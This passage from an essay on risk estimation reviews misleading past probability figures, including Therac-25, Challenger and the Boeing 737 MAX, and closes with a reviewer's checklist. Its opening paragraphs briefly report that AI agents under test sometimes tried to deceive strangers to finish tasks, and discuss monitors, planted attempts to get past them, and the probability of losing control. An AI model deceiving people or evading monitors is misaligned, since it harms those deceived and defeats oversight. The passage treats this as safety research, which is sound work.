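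Findings can also move between the groups. Before July 2026, the chance that an agent would try to deceive strangers to finish a test was a matter of belief, and AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable. There is now a rough rate for such attempts. Without waiting to refine it, AISI is building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it will require testers to justify internet access.

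### A number for loss of control

The best argument for estimating the probability of losing control is that developers already make decisions that depend on it. A company that releases an agent has in effect judged the risk to be low enough, and without an estimate nobody can see or challenge that judgment. Murray and colleagues add that current safety frameworks measure what a model can do instead of the risk, so a company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nuclear and space engineers have long estimated the chances of events that have rarely or never happened. The EU Code of Practice also expects an estimate, though it can be in words instead of numbers.

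Carlucci and colleagues can counter that nuclear engineers at least know what steps lead to a meltdown and have failure rates for the pumps. For loss of control, the same few experts would have to imagine both the steps and the rates. A capable agent, unlike a pump, might also look for paths the experts had left out. And a published figure of, say, one in 10,000 would probably reach a board meeting without its caveats.

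The arguments seem to favor giving probabilities to parts of the analysis, such as the share of planted attempts that get past the monitors, but not a single probability to the whole. A wide range for the whole can still help with some decisions. Suppose a company's experts put the yearly chance of a serious loss of control between one in 100,000 and one in 100, and the company values the damage at $10 billion, leaving aside harm to people. A safeguard that halves the chance is then worth between $50,000 and $50 million a year. If it costs $20,000 a year, the company should buy it, whichever expert is right. If it costs $1 million a year, it pays for itself only when the chance is above one in 5,000, and the experts can't say whether it is. The company also couldn't use their range to show that it meets a limit of one in 10,000.

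## Reviewing an estimate against past estimates that misled

If an analyst gives an STPA finding a probability, a manager or regulator may have to decide whether to rely on it. The event is usually too rare for a reviewer to test the figure directly. But engineers have relied on similar figures before, and some were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. For each of these errors, it's worth asking whether expressing the risk as a number caused the mistake, or whether someone overlooked a scenario that they would also have missed when rating the risk in words.

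### The Therac-25 and its reliable computer

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made to treat cancer. It could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment, and a turntable held equipment in the beam's path to convert it to X-rays and spread them. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would get a massive overdose. An earlier model had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but in the Therac-25 AECL left much of that job to software.

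AECL analysed the machine with a fault tree in March 1983. Leveson reports in *Medical Devices* that the tree gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion and "computer selects wrong mode" four in a billion, with no justification for either. AECL had left residual software errors out of the analysis, saying that extensive testing had reduced them, so the two figures seem to cover only hardware faults and random disturbances, such as a stray particle corrupting the computer's memory.

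It isn't clear whether anyone relied on those two figures, but a hospital relied on a later one. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL modified the machine and claimed that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of at least 100,000. A few months later, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) quotes the hospital's physicist, who explained that this claim was why the staff had not suspected an overdose.

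The analysis had left out what happened when an operator typed quickly. In Tyler, Texas, an operator entered "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, one part of the program missed it while another acted on it, so the beam no longer matched the turntable. Two patients in Tyler died after overdoses in March and April 1986. The first should have received 180 rads and may have received between 16,500 and 25,000. The machine overdosed six people in all between June 1985 and January 1987.

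The numbers were partly to blame here. The fault tree included "computer selects wrong mode", so a reader might have asked how the software could do that, but a probability of four in a billion made the question look pointless. A hospital then disregarded evidence from its own patient, partly because of the claim of a 100,000-fold improvement.

AECL used a much cruder figure in a later analysis, one failure per 10,000 hours for every kind of software error. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to giving every possible fault in a car the same failure rate. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code, but the inspection gave little confidence in the parts that controlled the beam's energy and scanning. AECL therefore added interlocks that worked without the computer. The poor estimate did little harm after that because the interlocks didn't depend on it.

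No government officially investigated the accidents. Leveson pieced her account together from lawsuits, letters and US Food and Drug Administration records, so it is less complete than an official accident report would be.

### Challenger and two estimates a thousand times apart

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

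The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

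NASA officials relied on similar optimism in a study of missions that would carry plutonium, where they wrote that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". For Challenger, they relied more on the success of earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded O-rings before without causing a disaster. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had not failed until it was cut three times as deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

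The managers also ignored the record of other rockets when they made their estimate. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. That count includes failures caused by design errors. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

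NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers' rate, so the accident supports the engineers' figure over the managers' by a factor of nearly 900. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

The engineers' estimate was about right, so this case seems a poor reason for engineers to stop estimating probabilities. People at NASA also knew about the erosion, so no scenario was missing. They explained it away with the "safety factor of three", which did not involve a probability. A manager willing to say 1 in 100,000 would presumably have been just as willing to say "improbable".

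Feynman also showed how to allow for undiscovered flaws. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, so his guess implied a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding any known problems. NASA managers had claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines.

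### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 has two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. When Boeing applied for certification, it estimated that a cell would overheat and vent its contents about once in ten million flight hours. Boeing relied on this assessment to show that the batteries were safe. The assessment had a gap that reviewers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not find.

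In January 2013 two batteries vented within ten days. One caught fire on an aircraft parked in Boston, and the other forced a flight in Japan to make an emergency landing. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, so the observed rate was nearly 400 times Boeing's forecast. At the forecast rate, the expected number of events in those hours was about 0.005, and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000.

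Boeing had assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, without a fire. In Boston, the heat spread from one cell to the other seven. The NTSB found that Boeing's assessment did not explicitly discuss this assumption, justify it or consider what would happen if it were wrong.

The tests had not exposed the problem either. The battery's manufacturer tested a design that differed from the final one and did not test it under the most severe conditions possible in service. The Japanese investigators, JTSB (2014), drove a nail into a cell to cause a short circuit. The battery overheated uncontrollably when its ground wire was connected as on the aircraft, but not without the wire.

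The temperature limit was also too high. Boeing allowed the battery to operate at up to 158°F (70°C), the same limit as for the nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft, but NTSB tests showed that these lithium-ion cells could start heating themselves at 144°F (62°C).

Both the frequency and the predicted consequences were therefore wrong. JTSB traced the frequency to failure rates for similar batteries, which it considered probably inappropriate, and noted that the fault tree did not assess the spread of heat between cells. A team that had rated cell venting as "remote" would have made the same mistake about the spread of heat. But the number made the error in frequency easier to detect, because two events in 52,000 hours clearly contradict a rate of one in ten million, while it's harder to say how many events would contradict "remote".

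A wider range of uncertainty would not have fixed the estimate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of NASA training slides by Siriwardana, gives error factors for data from different sources. An error factor of 3 means that the true value probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. The factors run from 3, for data on the same component on another launch vehicle, to 15, for non-expert judgment without a documented process. Even a factor of 15 is far below 400. These factors allow for imperfect data about a known event, not for a misunderstanding of how the battery behaves.

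The FAA grounded the American fleet until airlines had installed a modified battery, with a steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure helps regardless of how often cells vent. This proved useful because, by the JTSB's count, a third overheating event occurred before the fleet had reached 250,000 hours.

### The Boeing 737 MAX before the first crash

MCAS is the flight control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. Before certification, Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS wrongly pushing the nose down in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. A major condition is allowed to occur as often as about once in 100,000 flight hours.

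The rating of "major" depended on pilots noticing the movement and correcting it within about four seconds. Boeing relied on the rating in its design, and the FAA relied on it in approving the aircraft. The rating allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out that design, because no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

Boeing had left out the other problems pilots would face at the same time. US accident investigators found that its simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, such a fault made the control column shake and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Congressional investigators later reported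 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

Analysts normally give pilots credit when they classify a hazard. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* reproduces an example from ARP 4761 in which an aircraft can't slow down while taxiing. The hazard is classified as major if the crew gets no warning, and as having no safety effect if it does, because the crew will steer around any obstacles and call for a tug. The second classification may be reasonable on an empty taxiway, but it depends on how much room and time the crew has.

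The MAX rating was a word, not a probability, and its mistake was an assumption about people. A probability might even have helped, because someone would have had to estimate what share of crews would respond in time. That share can't have been 100%, given the test pilot's experience.

### The FAA's forecast after the first crash

The FAA did make such an estimate after the Lion Air crash. It calculated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. The calculation assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Congressional investigators published the analysis in December 2019.

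The FAA let the aircraft keep flying despite the alarming forecast of fifteen crashes. It had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and Boeing was working on new software. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

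A rough calculation shows how the same forecast could look tolerable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Only about 350 aircraft were in service at the time, and they would fly about 117 aircraft-years in four months, so the expected number of crashes in that period was about 0.012. A regulator could decide from that figure to wait for the software, although many people would consider even a 1% chance of a fatal crash too high.

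The estimate depended almost entirely on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. By then, two crews were known to have faced the fault, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first landed safely, and the second crashed the next day. Assuming that half of all crews would fail to respond correctly, instead of one in 100, raises the expected number of crashes over the four months to about 0.6. Two crews are a tiny sample, but they were good evidence against a failure rate as low as one in 100.

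The MAX's first crash had also come within about 18 months of the plane entering service, when the fleet was smaller. A crash that early would have been very unlikely at the FAA's forecast rate, which should have made the FAA doubt the forecast.

This case complicates Leveson's argument that numbers make people complacent. The forecast was frightening, but it didn't lead to a grounding. An analyst can't assume that anybody will act on an honest estimate. Still, Congress and the public could later see from the number what risk the FAA thought it was accepting, which a rating of "acceptable" would have hidden.

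### The Black Hawk and the naval vessel

Leveson describes two military assessments that her team compared with its own STPA results. This evidence is weaker than an accident investigation because she is the leading proponent of STPA and calls the evidence anecdotal herself.

The first was the manufacturer's safety assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The manufacturer rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. It considered only two protections, duplicate hardware and rigorous software development, and neither corrects a mistaken requirement. It also rated a loss of communications as relatively unlikely and assumed that pilots would respond properly when something failed.

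Leveson points out that a loss of communication had already contributed to a disaster in 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft had not been in proper contact with one another. The STPA covered conditions like these, but the official risk matrix did not.

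The assessment also included damage to a small auxiliary power unit that helps keep ice off the rotor blades when a generator fails. The STPA added the possibility that the unit works but the crew doesn't switch it on. An engineer could make the unit much more reliable without making the crew any more likely to switch it on.

This is good evidence that the official assessment was incomplete, but it isn't evidence that the assessment caused an accident. The 1994 shooting happened 18 years before the assessment, and Leveson doesn't report a later accident that it failed to predict. The assessment also gave its ratings in words rather than numbers, so the gaps were in the scenarios and the assumptions about people.

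Less detail is available about the naval vessel, which had a computerised system for holding its position. Its official risk assessment had limitations similar to the Black Hawk's, and also did not account for how much the likelihood of a loss could depend on conditions around the vessel. The people responsible for the vessel used the official assessment and ignored the STPA. Within two months of entering service, the vessel had hit a nuclear submarine and caused extensive damage.

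Leveson is rightly cautious in writing that the accident "sounds like" one of the scenarios in the STPA. An STPA can list hundreds of scenarios, so after a collision it isn't hard to find one that resembles it. The case would be much stronger if someone published the scenario as the team wrote it before the accident, alongside the investigators' findings.

### Sound estimates that nobody reports

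All these cases came to light because something went wrong or because a critic looked for faults. If a battery vents as rarely as its maker predicted, nobody writes a report about it. So the cases can't show what share of estimates are wrong. They will also make errors seem to be mostly underestimates, because an estimate that is too low may lead to an accident and an investigation, while one that is too high may only lead a company to buy a safeguard it didn't need.

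Some estimates in these cases turned out well, such as the shuttle engineers' 1 in 100. Youngblood and Dezfuli also say that doing probabilistic risk assessment for complex, high-stakes systems is better than not doing it, although people have sometimes misused the results. To test that claim, someone would need to compare every estimate in a set of old certification documents with what happened in service. A regulator could do this with records it already holds.

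In a European experiment, seven teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Nobody chose the plant for having had an accident, so the experiment avoided the problem of selection. Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the results, which Kurt Lauridsen and colleagues reported in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002). The teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed widely, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and their estimates of the consequences also differed.

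Leveson cites this exercise as a poor result for probabilistic risk analysis. The estimates were unsuitable for comparing a frequency with a fixed limit, because the plant could have passed with one team and failed with another. But the teams that used probabilities largely agreed on how to rank the accidents. That supports using estimates to decide what to work on first, even when their absolute values are unreliable.

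The agreement also has limits as evidence. Seven teams with similar training could all leave out the same scenario and still produce matching rankings. The plant was fairly conventional, so the exercise provides little evidence about software. Repeating it with several teams doing an STPA of one software-controlled system would show how far their lists of findings overlap.

In the accident cases, missing or mistaken assumptions did more harm than the decision to use a number. The Therac-25 case comes closest to an argument against using numbers, because unjustified figures discouraged people from examining the software. But AECL had already decided to leave software errors out of its analysis, and a rating of "negligible" might have discouraged people in much the same way.

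### A reviewer's checklist

The same few weaknesses recur often enough that a reviewer can check any estimate for them. The questions below use the pressure vessel's figure of 0.00001 overpressures a year as an example.

1. What is the number conditional on? The vessel's figure assumes that the software reports valve 1's position correctly. The analyst should put that condition in the same sentence as the number, so that nobody can quote one without the other. AECL's figure would have been much less reassuring as "one in 100 billion, if the software contains no errors". Siriwardana also advises analysts to note every assumption, because assumptions can have large effects on the estimate.

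2. Which scenarios did the analyst leave out? The reviewer can go through the STPA findings one by one and ask where each appears in the calculation, since leaving one out gives it a probability of zero. Youngblood and Dezfuli warn that analysts tend to do less modelling once the answer looks good enough, so the reviewer should ask why the work stopped where it did. It also helps to compare the result with the record of similar whole systems, as Feynman did with rockets.

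3. What does the estimate expect people to do, and how quickly? The vessel's figure assumes that the operator always tries valve 2 when valve 1 sticks. If the operator did so only half the time, overpressures would be about 50 times as frequent. The reviewer should ask who tested the response, and whether the test included the other alarms and distractions that the same fault would cause.

4. What does the estimate treat as independent? The vessel's figure multiplies the two valves' failure probabilities. If a tenth of valve failures came from a cause that disabled both valves, such as a maintenance mistake, overpressures would be about ten times as frequent. Leveson suspects that AECL got its 100,000-fold improvement by multiplying a switch's failure probability in this way. The reviewer should look for anything the parts share, including software, suppliers and the people who wrote the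 requirements.

5. What observation would force a revision? The analyst should answer this before the system enters service, when nobody has a reason to explain the observation away. At 0.00001 a year, a fleet of a hundred vessels has only a 2% chance of any overpressure in 20 years, so a single one should reopen the analysis. The owner shouldn't wait for that, though. If the panel shows valve 1 as open during a maintenance test when the valve is shut, the figure is already wrong. Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend describing a system's normal behaviour in advance and revisiting the safety case whenever the system departs from it. They note that the problems behind the losses of Challenger and Columbia had both appeared on earlier flights. The owner should also decide in advance what to do in response, such as taking the vessels out of service until someone has read the code.
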